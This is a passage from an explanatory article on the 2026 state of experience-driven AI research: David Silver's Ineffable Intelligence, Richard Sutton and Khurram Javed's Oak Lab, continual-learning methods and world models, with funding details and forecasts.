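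A system can also learn from consequences without being rewarded for good ones. A world model improves by comparing its predictions with what happened, so it learns as much from a failed plan as from a successful one. A wholesaler could use a world model to predict how restaurants would respond to a discount, and let a manager decide whether to offer it. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar, disinterested predictor. As a further safeguard, nobody would reward or select it for what happens after people use it. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, would put the world model inside an agent that uses it to plan for reward.

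### Where the programme stands in 2026

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first round of venture funding (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

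Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that neither imitates people nor trains on human data first. They work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company. The system would learn in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation, at least to begin with. There, outcomes can arrive quickly and the agent can't harm anyone, but any inaccuracies in the simulation would affect what it learns.

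Ineffable Intelligence has attracted funding, but FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, written after the company's computers came online in June, found no papers, demonstrations or benchmark results. Its median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, with an 80% range from February 2027 to June 2030, and it considers games or other simulated environments the most likely subject.

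Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. They had both worked at Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed say that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They distrust simulators built by people because mistakes in them remain until a person notices. Javed wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go. This seems to differ from Ineffable's starting point.

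The main obstacle is that a neural network updated on one new example at a time tends to lose what it learned earlier. Javed says that the coding tool Cursor avoids this by updating its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users, but most agents would have only their own experience to learn from. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new random units to the network. Before founding the company, he and his colleagues published a method for the second part, called continual backprop, in *Nature*. He hopes to combine both parts "in the next couple years".

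Sutton also argued in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo counts against his conclusion. Because a laboratory evaluated its proposals, GPT-5 found a cheaper way to make a protein even though its weights never changed.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed considers this impossible with today's hardware but feasible in five to ten years. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton presented a design called OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July, in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. Sutton said that nobody can build it yet, and that artificial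 general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.
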